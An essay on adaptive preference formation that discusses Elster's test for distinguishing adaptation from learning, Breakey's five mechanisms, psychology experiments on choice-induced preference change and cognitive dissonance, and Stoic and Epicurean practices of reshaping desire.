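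Things are worse when people come to like the restriction itself, as the students who drove a lot came to view lower speed limits more favourably. Lower limits may well be a good idea, but the same process could lead people to favour a bad restriction. Following Veyne, Elster says that the mechanism of sour grapes may easily lead subjects to glorify their rulers, which is a sweet lemon in the table's terms. A subject who has come to admire the ruler may gladly pay taxes that he might still grumble about if he had merely decided that liberty is overrated.

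## How adaptation differs from learning, habituation and acquired taste

The graduate who came to find insurance fascinating may have been making the best of a job she was stuck with, or she may have discovered that insurance is interesting. Elster proposed to distinguish adaptation from learning by what happens when the old situation returns. If her old preference returns too, she had adapted, and if the new one lasts, she had learned something.

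### The labourer who moves to the city

Elster introduces this test in his chapter for Sen and Williams, using the example of a farm labourer who earns 80 a week and could earn 100 in a factory, but does not want to move to the city. He may like being his own master, or the things he buys may be cheaper in the country. The usual inference is that country life is worth at least 20 a week to him, so moving him to the city would make him worse off. Amartya Sen objects, in a passage Elster quotes, that "an initial reluctance to move does not imply a perpetual dislike". If the labourer would come to like the city, 20 a week is a poor measure of what he would lose by moving.

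Suppose he moves, and two years later he would not go back. He may have discovered pleasures in city life that he could not have imagined on the farm. Elster thinks that, in that case, sending him back would not by itself make him prefer the country again, though he might change his mind if he learned still more about the two lives. Or he may have got used to the city and resigned himself to it, in which case moving back to the farm could restore his old preference.

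If the labourer's preference changed through learning, a utilitarian can give the new preference more weight than the old one, because the labourer now knows both lives and used to know only one. Elster calls such preferences informed. They are still the labourer's own, not ones a wiser person chose for him. A government could help people form them by letting them try new ways of living without committing themselves. But Elster warns that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose with "more information, but also with less character".

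If the labourer has merely adapted, he will prefer whichever place he lives in. An official could then justify moving him to the city, or back to the country, on the grounds that he would approve afterwards. Elster concludes that Sen's argument, as he reads it, would make it unnecessary to consider preferences at all. A utilitarian can avoid this problem if he can measure satisfaction, but not if he has only rankings. If country life gives a contented countryman 6 units of satisfaction and city life gives a contented townsman 8, then by that measure the labourer should move to the city.

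A preference that reverts when options change is not necessarily freer than the one it replaces. Elster says that a change in options may release a person from adaptation or may just lead her to adapt again, and the labourer who returns to the farm and prefers it has adapted again. Elster's proof of release is that a person now most wants something outside her options. If the academy reopened and Marta wanted a place, this proof would be missing, because her wants would again match what she could have.

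Even when people who have made a move approve of it, their approval is weaker evidence than it looks. *Aspiration Traps* (Heifetz and Minelli, 2015) studies big choices, such as getting an education or leaving a remote farm for a city, that shape people's outlook and so how they later judge those choices. In its example, a woman chooses how much schooling to get and then how much time to put into a risky venture instead of safe work. The venture succeeds half the time. Schooling reduces her losses if the venture fails, but also makes her too optimistic.

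| Schooling | Her estimate of the chance of success | Time spent on the venture | Her happiness, less the cost of schooling | Does she regret her choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 0 | No |
| A little | 70% | 47% | 0.09 | No |
| A lot | 78% | 95% | 0.19 | Yes, she thinks it was too much |

Someone with no schooling and someone with a little are both satisfied with their choice, although the second is happier. Someone with a lot is the happiest but has regrets. These happiness figures also depend on the woman in the model's own estimate of her chances. At the true odds, the figure is about −0.09 for a little schooling and about −0.28 for a lot, both worse than for none. Unlike her, the labourer has at least lived both on the farm and in the city, but he now judges the farm from memory, with tastes he acquired in the city.

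### Hard cases for the test

Elster admits that the test can fail, because a change can be irreversible without being due to learning, and people can lose a preference they learned. Outside the labourer's case, the test gives mixed results.

A man might go to the opera to please his wife, be bored for five evenings and love it by the tenth. If the opera company then goes bankrupt, he still loves opera and misses it. By Elster's test he has learned something, which seems right, though it is not obvious what. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes preference changes that come from new information from fundamental ones, in which a person comes to want something different. The man may always have wanted music to move him and found out that opera does, or he may have come to want something new. Either change could survive the bankruptcy, so Elster's test does not separate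 them.

He might also lose his love of opera and come to think it overrated, with the nearest opera house 200 miles away. Elster says that a learned preference should not be reversible just by putting its object out of reach, and so would have to say that the man had never learned to love opera. More likely the man did learn to love it, and then adapted to losing it. The same goes for Marta's love of music. Taking an option away can itself cause sour grapes, so it is a bad way to find out whether an earlier preference was adaptive.

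*Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) lists habit among economists' explanations of unstable preferences. Habit makes it unclear when to check whether a preference has reversed. After ten years in the city, the labourer is used to lit streets and late shops. Back on the farm, he misses them for two years and then stops. Anyone who asks him after six months will conclude that he had learned something, while anyone who asks after three years will conclude that he had adapted. Elster does not say how long to wait. A reversal also does not distinguish habit from adaptation in the narrower sense, because the labourer might have got used to the city just as thoroughly if his old job had stayed open and he had never felt stuck.

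Elster raises the case of addiction. For example, a soldier might start smoking because the army hands out cigarettes, and still crave them after he leaves. His preference outlasts the situation that produced it, but he has not learned that cigarettes are good. Smoking caused the craving, and would have caused it however many other pleasures he had available. He may also wish he didn't want to smoke, whereas Marta has no wish to like music again.

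Addiction is also a problem for Elster's proof of release, since a man addicted to buying things always wants more than he can have. When Elster discusses the Industrial Revolution, he accepts that the pursuit of material goods eventually turns from a liberation into an addiction. He judges that this does not happen in the early stages, but the proof of release cannot show when it does.

Sour grapes can outlast their cause too. Suppose the academy reopens after fifteen years and Marta still finds music shallow. She has written essays against the concert repertoire, and most of her friends agree with her. She no longer needs the opinion to make her loss bearable, but she has other reasons to keep it. By the test, she learned something, even though she didn't reach her opinion by investigating music. Elster says only that adaptation *permits* a reversal, so he can still call her preference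 adaptive. But then the survival of a preference does not show that it was learned.

The opposite mistake occurs when people forget what they have learned. A woman from a farm spends a year in the city and finds that she likes living among strangers. She goes home, and twenty years later she remembers mostly the noise and prefers the country again. The test would classify her liking for the city as mere adaptation, although she had learned something about herself and later forgotten it.

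These mistakes arise because restoring the old situation shows whether a preference depends on a person's present circumstances, whereas Elster wants to know how it arose. A more direct test is to ask whether the change would have happened if the option had stayed open. Laurin and her colleagues made this kind of comparison by using a phone ban in India, which took no options away from the American participants. A researcher could likewise compare the labourer with others who moved to the city and could go back whenever they liked. People pick up a taste for opera, a habit or an addiction with all their options open, so this comparison would distinguish these from adaptation. However, it needs groups of people and would not settle what happened to Marta.

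### Breakey's five mechanisms

Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), argues that critics of adaptive preferences have conflated several psychological changes. He distinguishes five and leaves aside others, including learning to enjoy an activity by taking part in it. For example, five pianists who once hoped to enter the academy might all say no when the ministry asks whether they would still like a place.

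One woman has joined a church that condemns performing as vanity. She still longs to play, but thinks it would be wrong to. An observer might notice that she avoids concerts and is uneasy when she hears a piano. Reopening the classes would not change her answer. Breakey calls this moral condemnation of a desire "moral obloquy", and it leaves the desire in place.

Another person also still wants to play music, but years of failure have taught her that nothing she does helps, or other people have convinced her that her wishes don't count. Breakey calls this resignation. From outside, she looks passive, usually about much more than music, and she might not apply even if the academy had a place for her. Breakey thinks resignation explains many supposed cases of adaptive preference. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought abuse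 was bad but something women had to put up with. Breakey replies that Vasanti hated the abuse and accepted it, but never came to prefer it.

A third pianist has stopped wanting the career because wanting it made her miserable and she had no prospect of success. Breakey calls this *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and defends it at length. The pianist may have planned the change as carefully as Owen did, or just told herself to get over it and put the sheet music in the attic. Breakey also counts people who never reflect on the change, provided they are aware on some level that they are making no progress. To an observer, the pianist seems content and has nothing against music. If the classes reopened, she might well start wanting a place again, because her reason for giving up the wish would be gone. So a preference can change back even when the person changed it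 knowingly and for a good reason.

The fourth believes that a musician's life is not worth having for anyone. Breakey reserves the name "sour grapes" for this case, so his use of the term is narrower than Elster's and locates the fault in a belief. She thinks she has discovered the truth about music, and her belief shows in her advice to her niece not to take lessons. Breakey's own example is a woman who decides, under an illiberal regime, that she would prefer not to have a working life. He thinks that this can be rational, but that she falls into sour grapes if she concludes that a working life is wrong for all women, including her daughters, whatever the regime.

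The last pianist feels distaste whenever music comes up and can think only of its defects. Breakey describes this as a habit of thought and a colouring of mood, which hide a continuing desire. This pianist sounds like the fourth, and perhaps more bitter. But when the classes reopen, she soon applies and admits that she always wanted to go.

Breakey thinks Elster was really describing this habitual disparagement. That would explain why the change reverses so quickly, why Elster speaks of habituation, why people disparage what they can't have instead of praising what they can, and why they overshoot. If Breakey is right, Elster's test works best when people's preferences haven't really changed and they are only disparaging what they still want. Elster would then have to drop his condition that preferences change, or concede that his clearest cases don't meet it.

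Breakey's account fits the fox and perhaps Marta, but fits the labourer badly. The labourer can get used to the city without thinking badly of farms, and nothing in Elster's description suggests that he secretly longs for a farm. Elster also imagines that the move leads the labourer to prefer the mechanised farming methods he used to rank last, which scorn for the countryside would not explain.

### Precommitment, manipulation and attribute weighting

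In *precommitment*, a person removes an option in advance because of a preference she already has. For example, someone who wants to save might put her money in an account she cannot touch for five years. Here the preference causes the restriction, whereas in adaptation the restriction causes the preference. Precommitment can turn into adaptation, however. Elster warns that the preference may come to depend on the restriction it caused, so by the third year the saver might still want to save only because she cannot reach the money.

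In manipulation, someone else sets out to change a person's desires, and they can do so even when no option is out of reach. If the ministry had run a campaign to persuade young people that concert careers were selfish, it could have put them off music even in towns where the classes were still open.

A preference can also reverse because a person weighs an object's attributes differently. Suppose someone scores a career in music at 9 for interest and 2 for pay, and an office career at 4 and 8. If interest counts for 60 per cent, music totals 6.2 and the office 5.6. If it counts for 40 per cent, music totals 4.8 and the office 6.4, with the original scores unchanged. This can happen while both careers are still open. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues review evidence that people rank options differently when they see them side by side than when they judge each alone, and propose that this happens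 because some attributes are harder to evaluate than others. The weights may also shift because an option is out of reach, which is one way adaptation works.

The entries below describe typical cases.

| Mechanism | Cause | Is the person aware of the cause? | Does the change reverse when the old situation returns? | Does a belief change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference formation (Elster) | Distress at wanting something out of reach | No | Often, unless it has hardened | Not necessarily |
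| Learning, including acquired taste | Experience of the thing | Usually | No, unless she forgets or adapts to losing it | Usually |
| Habituation | Repeated exposure | Sometimes | Yes, but slowly | Not necessarily |
| Addiction | Consuming the thing | Often | Often not | Not necessarily |
| Moral condemnation | Argument, upbringing or indoctrination | She knows the belief, but perhaps not its source | No | Yes, about what is right |
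| Resignation | Repeated failure or attacks on self-esteem | Partly | Not by itself | Yes, about whether her wishes matter or can succeed |
| Hellenistic adaptation | Unhappiness from a wish with little chance of success | Anywhere from dimly to fully | It may, since the reason for it has gone | Not about the object's worth |
| Sour grapes (Breakey) | Inability to get the thing | No | Only if she corrects the belief | Yes, about the object's worth |
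| Habitual disparagement | Inability to get the thing | Not at the time | Yes, quickly | No, only mood and attention |
| Precommitment | A preference she already has | Yes | There is no change to reverse | No |
| Manipulation | Another person's plan | Usually not | It depends on the method | Often |
| Attribute weighting | How she compares the options | Seldom | Yes, if she compares them as before | No |

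## Experiments on how choices and barriers change preferences

Elster named the reduction of cognitive dissonance as one way people stop wanting what they cannot have. Psychologists have tested Festinger's theory of dissonance since the 1950s, often by asking people to argue against their own opinions or to choose between things. Choosing is a little like being shut out, because someone who takes one of two posters has to go without the other, but she could have had it, while the fox could never have had the grapes. Experiments that put something out of people's reach are closer to the fable. The experiments on choice are still useful because they show how easily a researcher can mistake a fixed preference for a changed one.

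### Choosing between two posters

Suppose a graduate turns down a job in Bristol for one in Leeds. On Festinger's theory, every attraction of the Bristol job and every drawback of the Leeds job now clashes with her decision, which is unpleasant. She can't easily undo the decision, so she comes to think better of the Leeds job and worse of the Bristol one. If the two jobs were almost equally attractive, more clashes with her decision, and her opinions should change more.

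In 1956 Jack Brehm, who later proposed the theory of reactance, devised an experiment to test this. Psychologists call it the *free-choice* design, and it has three stages.

1. A participant ranks or rates a set of goods, such as fifteen posters.
2. The experimenter offers her a choice between two that she placed close together, say her 7th and her 9th, and she takes one.
3. She ranks or rates the whole set again.

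The researcher then adds the number of places the chosen poster rose to the number the rejected one fell. This total is the *spread*. If the participant chooses her 7th-ranked poster over her 9th and later ranks them 6th and 11th, the spread is 1 + 2 = 3.

For half a century, studies repeatedly found a positive average spread, which was larger after close choices, as the theory predicts. Most psychologists concluded that choosing changes preferences, though they disagreed about why. Daryl Bem, for example, argued that people learn what they like partly by noticing what they choose, a process that requires no discomfort.

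Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that the spread would be positive even if nobody's preferences had changed. A person's rating of a poster is only a rough guide to how much she likes it. Her choice gives further evidence of what she likes, and the researcher uses that choice to decide which poster's rating is expected to rise.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose 180 people look at a picture of a harbour and a picture of a forest. Half like the harbour at 7 out of 10 and the forest at 5, and the other half the reverse. Their tastes never change, but they rate carelessly, so each rating is equally likely to be exactly right, a point too high or a point too low.

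The researcher selects the people who gave both pictures the same rating. Someone who prefers the harbour gives equal ratings only if she marks it down to 6 and the forest up to 6. The chance of both errors is one in nine, so about 20 of the 180 people qualify. Each then chooses the picture she really prefers. When they rate the pictures again, their errors cancel out on average.

| | First rating | Real liking throughout | Average second rating |
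|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen picture | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Rejected picture | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The spread is 2, although nobody's taste has changed. If two of the 20 people pick the wrong picture by accident, the spread falls to 1.6, and if everyone chooses by coin toss, it falls to zero. The false effect arises because people's choices are evidence of their tastes.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated this on a computer. Ten artificial participants with fixed tastes rated 80 items, chose between pairs and rated the items again, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment 10,000 times. The ratings of chosen items rose and those of rejected items fell. This spread almost vanished when one item in a pair was clearly better, because the choice then added little information to the ratings. When both items were attractive, most of the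 spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating. Dissonance theory also predicts both of these patterns, so finding them in real people supports the theory less than psychologists had thought.

Earlier researchers had often used control groups, whose members rated everything twice without choosing. But the researchers usually excluded people who chose the item they had ranked lower, which about a quarter of people do. They could not exclude the same sort of people from the control group, because they didn't know what its members would have chosen.

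Chen and Risen had everyone choose, but half did so only after the second ranking. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints and chose between their 7th and 9th. The average spread was 2.20 places for students who chose between the two rankings and 1.75 for those who had not yet chosen, a difference well within chance. These students had made a dozen choices and would receive only one of the prints, so perhaps they had little to feel uneasy about. In a second experiment, 100 students made a single choice that counted and were certain to get what they chose. The spread was then 1.94 for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. If the gap is real, choosing caused about half of the spread.

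### Whether choosing changes anything

Chen and Risen also tried to prove mathematically that fixed tastes always produce a positive spread. They assumed that ratings are right on average, that ratings contain some error, and that people choose what they prefer more often than not. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi refute the claim by describing artificial people who meet all three assumptions but can produce a negative spread. The claim holds when both items received the same first rating, as the two pictures did.

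Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that researchers should abandon Brehm's design, since a sound test should find no change in people whose tastes are fixed. But they think the old results remain informative, because an error that can push the spread either way doesn't explain well why the spread was almost always positive. This is a fair point about the literature as a whole, but it doesn't apply to experiments that paired items with equal ratings, where the error always pushes the spread up.

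Better evidence comes from experiments in which the choices people believe they made do not reflect their tastes. Tali Sharot and colleagues led participants to believe they had made choices that the experimenters had settled in advance, and still found a positive spread. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, in which a participant chooses the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly treats the other face as the one she chose. When participants saw the same pairs again, they more often chose the faces they had originally rejected, and rated those faces as more attractive. Their original tastes cannot explain this, because they had preferred the other faces.

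Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. On average, choosing changed preferences by 0.40 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that publication bias explained the result. So the effect seems to be real but modest, and the older studies will have exaggerated it.

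Choosing something may not always make people like it more. *Does choice change preferences* describes a large online experiment with lotteries for real money, in which the researchers effectively randomised what people first chose and fixed their analysis in advance. They found no evidence that choosing a lottery makes people like it more. Lotteries have stated odds and prizes, which may leave people less room to change their minds about them than about faces or paintings.

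Even if the effect is real, dissonance may not be the cause. Lee and Holyoak (2024) connect it with "value refinement", in which people who have to decide between two things think harder about them and get a clearer idea of how much they value each. Elster would call that learning. The spread is also hard to interpret because it adds the chosen poster's rise to the rejected poster's fall, so a spread of 2 might mean only that the chosen poster rose by two places. Choosing would then have made people like the chosen poster more (sweet lemons) without making them like the rejected one less (sour grapes).

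### Arguing for a view one rejects

Another classic test of dissonance theory is the *induced-compliance* design, in which people act against their own opinion and the experimenter checks whether that opinion changes. In early versions, participants received either a small or a large payment. Those paid little had less excuse for what they did, so the theory predicts that they, rather than those paid a lot, will change their minds. Later experimenters instead varied how free people felt to refuse. A student who knows she could have refused to write an essay can't tell herself she was only following instructions.

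In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, students who opposed an alcohol ban changed their opinion more after choosing to argue for it than students in the comparison groups did. The effect was 2.40 standard deviations, six times the average in the meta-analysis of free choice, but each group had only ten students.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the experimenters told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. They asked some students to write arguments for the rise but stressed that it was "completely up to you", and simply instructed others to write them. A third group was free to refuse, but had the neutral task of proposing other policies for the university to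 look into. The averages below leave out, among others, students who had guessed the purpose of the study.

| | Free to refuse, argued for the rise | Instructed to argue for the rise | Free to refuse, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
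| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who argued for the rise came to oppose it a little less, and it made no difference whether they had been free to refuse. The result was the same when the researchers excluded students who had refused to write or had argued for the wrong side.

Willem Sleegers, one of the project's leaders, told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect of the essay itself "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. On this reading, the students' attitudes changed because what they wrote was inconsistent with what they thought. But the students may just have persuaded themselves, since anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them good. Vaidis and colleagues answer that self-persuasion doesn't require people to feel conflicted, and that students who argued for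 the rise did feel more conflicted than those who wrote neutral essays.

The answer is only partly convincing. Among students who had argued freely, those who said they had felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that discomfort had produced the change of opinion. The students described their feelings only after giving their opinions, so those who changed their minds may then have remembered the task as less unpleasant. But the experiment does not show that people changed their minds to feel better, which is the part of dissonance theory that Elster needs.

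In criticising the replication, the psychologists Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who had been instructed to write still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt, rather than by what the experimenter had told them. Among students who had argued for the unwelcome policy, only those who felt free had changed their opinions to match their essays.

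Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, urge caution about this because nobody had planned the analysis in advance and feeling free may not be what changed students' minds. A student with strong opinions may feel less free when she has to argue against them, and she will also be harder to persuade. Sleegers and colleagues also found nine earlier studies whose authors counted them as support for the theory although the instructed group had felt even freer.

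Their survey of the earlier literature is perhaps more damaging than the replication. They found 104 experiments of this type, with an average of about 17 people per condition, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 people per condition. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to use the new data to compare 18 countries and test whether people's reactions to inconsistency depend on how they see themselves in relation to others.

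The failure to find an effect of freedom is less of a problem for Elster than for many psychologists. If people felt dissonance only about their own free actions, dissonance could not explain why Marta turned against music, since she did not close the academy herself. The experiment gives Elster little support, though, because none of the students lost anything they wanted.

### Elections, bans and prizes

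People tend to expect what they want. In one study of the 1980 American presidential election, the correlation between favouring a candidate and expecting him to win was 0.51. This could be wishful thinking, in which a voter's hopes affect her expectations, or adaptation, in which her expectations affect her hopes. Researchers can't tell which from a correlation alone, so they have to change what people expect and see whether what they want changes too.

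Just before the 2000 election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party, and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable the better his chances seemed, whether or not he was their own. As Bush's chances seemed to improve, Democrats thought somewhat better of Bush (sweet lemons) and somewhat worse of Gore (sour grapes).

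The shift in preferences depended on people caring about the result. This counts against the idea that people just like to side with a winner, since those with no party should then have been the easiest to sway. Kay and colleagues found the same in a second study, in which 203 students read about a rise or cut in tuition fees that was more or less likely to happen. When students had reason to care about the fee change, they judged it more desirable the likelier it was, even if it was a rise.

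Kay and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tom Pyszczynski, which is closer to the fable because it involved a prize. People who thought they had little chance of winning a lottery found the prize less attractive than people who thought they had a good chance, but only if the prize was large. Kay and colleagues remark that the fox would have had no need to disparage the grapes if she had not cared about reaching them.

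These studies support Elster's second condition, that people's preferences change because something is out of reach. They also give some support to the fourth, that the change relieves frustration, since people who had nothing to be frustrated about didn't change their preferences. This support is indirect, however, because nobody measured the frustration.

The election study also seems to conflict with Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's finding that people resist a restriction that might still fail. Voters warmed to a disliked candidate who would probably win, even though he might still lose. Perhaps reading about a possible phone ban provokes reactance because the ban threatens a freedom drivers have, while no single voter was ever free to decide who would be president.

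Most of these participants were responding to something that had not yet happened. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied what happens when an expected change takes effect. People in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably in the first days after it took effect than in the last days before. Views shifted the same way among people in Ontario when a ban on smoking in certain places took effect, and among Americans when Donald Trump became president.

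Americans had known since November who would be inaugurated in January, so they learned nothing new about the outcome on the day. Laurin's result therefore suggests that living under an arrangement has an effect beyond that of expecting it. If so, Marta might have adapted less when the ministry announced its decision than on the first day of a term without classes. Laurin could not randomly assign people to answer before or after the change, and news coverage may also have changed, but she compared periods only days apart and reports further evidence against other explanations. She measured how people viewed the new arrangement. A smoker can come to approve of a ban and still want a cigarette as much as ever, so the studies are better evidence of sweet lemons than of sour grapes.

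### Whether people notice the change

Elster's third condition is that people adapt without being aware of it. In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues seemed to have strong evidence for something similar. They gave Brehm's test to patients with amnesia, who ranked art prints, chose between pairs and ranked the prints again. The patients showed a positive spread, as healthy people did. Choosing seemed to change people's preferences even if they did not remember having chosen, and people who don't remember a choice can hardly be justifying it to themselves on purpose.

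But this experiment used the flawed design. Chen and Risen point out that the students in their own study who chose last were in much the same position as the patients. They made their choice after ranking the prints twice, so they had no choice to remember during the second ranking. They still showed a positive spread, which their choice can't have caused. The patients' preferences may therefore never have changed.

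Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom tested four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys in 2007, using stickers for the children and sweets for the monkeys. The experimenters found three items that a child or monkey seemed to like equally. They offered a choice between two of them, then between the rejected item and the third. They reasoned that if the first choice had no effect, the rejected item would be picked half the time. Children picked it only 37 per cent of the time, but 53 per cent when an experimenter had made the first choice for them.

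Chen and Risen show that half is the wrong figure. Suppose a child has a slight but stable preference among items A, B and C, and chooses A over B. Three orders of preference are consistent with that choice.

| Order of preference | Winner when B meets C |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| C, A, B | C |

If these orders are equally common, children will choose B a third of the time even if none of them has changed their mind. The observed 37 per cent is close to that. When the experimenter chooses first, the child reveals no preference, so all six orders remain possible and children should choose B half the time, as they roughly did.

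In 2010, Egan and her colleagues published a new version of the experiment in which children and monkeys made the first choice blind, and again reported that choosing had affected their preferences. A blind choice can't reveal an existing preference, so the objection doesn't apply to this version. The result suggests that choosing can change preferences in creatures that don't reflect on their own motives. But Elster's condition concerns people who could notice what is happening to them and don't, rather than creatures that are unable to notice.

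It is also unclear whether adults can adjust their preferences in this way without memory. *Shaping Preferences Through Memory* describes a suggestion that people adjust their preferences partly by recalling what they chose, and that older people may therefore adjust less. The study tested this idea on only 33 people, so it is no stronger evidence than the study of amnesic patients.

The choice-blindness experiments may be the best evidence that ordinary adults can be ignorant of why their preferences changed. A participant who was deceived by the switch came to like a face because she wrongly believed she had chosen it, and she didn't know that this was the reason. But the experimenter caused her ignorance, so her case is more like manipulation than adaptation. The experiments on barriers are even less informative, since a change in someone's rating doesn't show whether she could have explained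 it. Laurin and her colleagues found that people accept restrictions more readily when their minds are busy, but this doesn't settle whether they know they are adapting, because people do many things without effort while knowing that they are doing them.

### Whether people want less or only expect less

Nearly all these experiments measure preferences by asking for a rating, and people can give a rating without meaning it, just as Barry suspected that the fox didn't mean what he said about the grapes. A student who has just written in favour of higher fees may rate them favourably to avoid looking inconsistent, and a Democrat may speak kindly of Bush to seem a good loser.

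Participants in the choice-blindness study later chose the faces they had once rejected, which matters because choices are harder to explain away. The experiments on barriers lack an equally good check. It would help to know whether voters who thought less of Gore also gave him less money, or whether people who disparaged a prize would have sold their tickets for less. Even these results would be hard to interpret, because people have good reason to give less to a candidate who will probably lose and to accept less for a ticket that probably won't win.

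A harder problem is that people may sincerely report a change in what they want when their wants have not changed. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (2020), ran six experiments with 1,304 people on how failure affects the value people place on success. Those who had done badly at a first attempt predicted that they would feel less joy if they did well later. But when they did succeed, they felt as much joy as others did.

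Failure had probably made them misjudge how success would feel. If so, their mistake was like the fox's about how the grapes would taste, and Elster would not count it as a change of desire.

The participants may instead have really cared less about success after failing, then begun to care again once they could have it. Elster also says that a preference may revert when the option comes back within reach, and the participants reported their joy after they had succeeded, when they no longer had any reason to think little of success. Measuring joy at that point can't distinguish a desire that never went away from one that came back. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure how much people wanted success while they still thought it was beyond them, for instance by offering everyone the same small chance of it and seeing how hard they would work for that chance.

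Both readings matter to the official who asks former applicants whether they would like a place at the academy. If Marta resembles the people in these experiments, she says no because she underestimates how much she would enjoy playing. A utilitarian who counts the happiness people actually feel could then set her answer aside as a bad forecast, without deciding whether it is autonomous. He could not set Owen's answer aside for that reason, because Owen never came to expect less enjoyment from music.

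But Marta may not resemble the people in these experiments, who were tracked over a short time and, in the experiments on failure, succeeded soon after failing. She has disliked music for years. If the ministry gave her a place tomorrow, she might enjoy it as much as she would have at twenty, or she might find the same forty pieces as tedious as she expects.

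## Character planning and the ancient traditions of reshaping desire

Unlike the people in these experiments, Owen set out to change what he wanted, making himself care about history after he lost the piano. Stoics, Epicureans and Buddhists taught people to reshape their desires on purpose some two thousand years before Elster called it *character planning*.

In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Elster describes someone who sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change his wants so that he can satisfy more of them. This requires a higher-order preference, action on that preference, and an intended change of desire. If Owen had wished that he cared about history but done nothing about it, he would not have planned anything. If he had enrolled on the history course to please his father and then come to love the subject, his action would have changed his desires, but not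 on purpose.

Character planning does not guarantee autonomy. Elster mentions people who are addicted to will-power. A man who cannot stop testing himself might give up sugar, then heating, then company, and his wish to want less would be as compulsive as any craving. Elster thinks such cases matter little. He claims only that character planning can make people better off without making them less autonomous.

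### How much to go on wanting

Elster says that a planner can, at least in principle, make his wants match his possibilities exactly or "differ optimally" from them. He thinks a planner might leave some wants unsatisfied on purpose because happiness requires looking forward to things as well as getting them. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that lacking some of what one wants is "an indispensable part of happiness".

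Elster gives no figures, but suppose each unmet want gives a person 4 units of pleasure from looking forward to satisfying it, and frustration grows with the square of the number of unmet wants.

| Unmet wants | Pleasure of looking forward | Frustration | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

Someone with five unmet wants is miserable. If he adapts, he ends up with no unmet wants, and may even stop wanting things he could have. A planner would stop at two, which in Elster's view leaves him better off than if he had adapted or kept all five.

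This argument works only for wants that a person has some hope of satisfying. Owen can look forward to writing a history of the local canal, even if he may never finish it. Wanting a concert career would only frustrate him, because he knows he will never have one and so cannot look forward to it. Elster himself speaks of wants that are somewhat, but not too far, beyond our means.

A utilitarian could accept all this and plan for the best amount of frustration. Elster disagrees with utilitarians about frustration beyond that amount, which he thinks may still be worth having if people need it to become autonomous.

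### The Stoics

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy around AD 100, begins his handbook, the *Enchiridion*, by separating what is up to us (our opinions, desires and efforts) from what is not (our bodies, property and reputations). In a passage that Breakey quotes, he warns that anyone who desires things outside his control "must necessarily be disappointed". That is an exaggeration, because people often get such things. Epictetus could reply that they will still worry about losing them.

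The Stoics wanted to change people's judgements of value. They held that only virtue is good and that health and money, though usually worth choosing, cannot make a life go well or badly. On their theory, to desire something is to judge it good, so a person who corrects the judgement loses the desire.

One exercise is to wish with a reservation. Epictetus advises people going to the public baths to remind themselves that others there splash, push and steal, and to tell themselves that they want both to bathe and to keep their minds in good order. If someone then spoils the bath, they can still have the other thing they wanted. A pianist might likewise want to enter the academy "unless something prevents it". If the academy then closes its classes, her wish has already allowed for this. But the reservation is only a trick of wording if she still wants the place unconditionally, so she has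 to practise until it is part of what she wants.

Another exercise is to rehearse losses. Epictetus tells his pupil to think of a favourite cup as a thing that breaks, and works up to thinking of his wife and children as mortal. The pupil hasn't lost any of them yet, so he is not responding to frustration. Elster counts the Stoics as character planners, so his description of someone who notices that he is frustrated must be of a typical case, and people can also plan for limits they don't yet face.

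### Epicurus

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus divides desires into natural and groundless ones. He says that only some of the natural ones are necessary, whether for happiness, bodily comfort or life itself. Hunger is natural and necessary, a wish for expensive fish is presumably natural but unnecessary, and a wish for statues in one's honour is groundless. He thinks people should keep the necessary desires, which are easy to satisfy, and be ready to drop the rest, because the aim of life is to be free from pain and fear.

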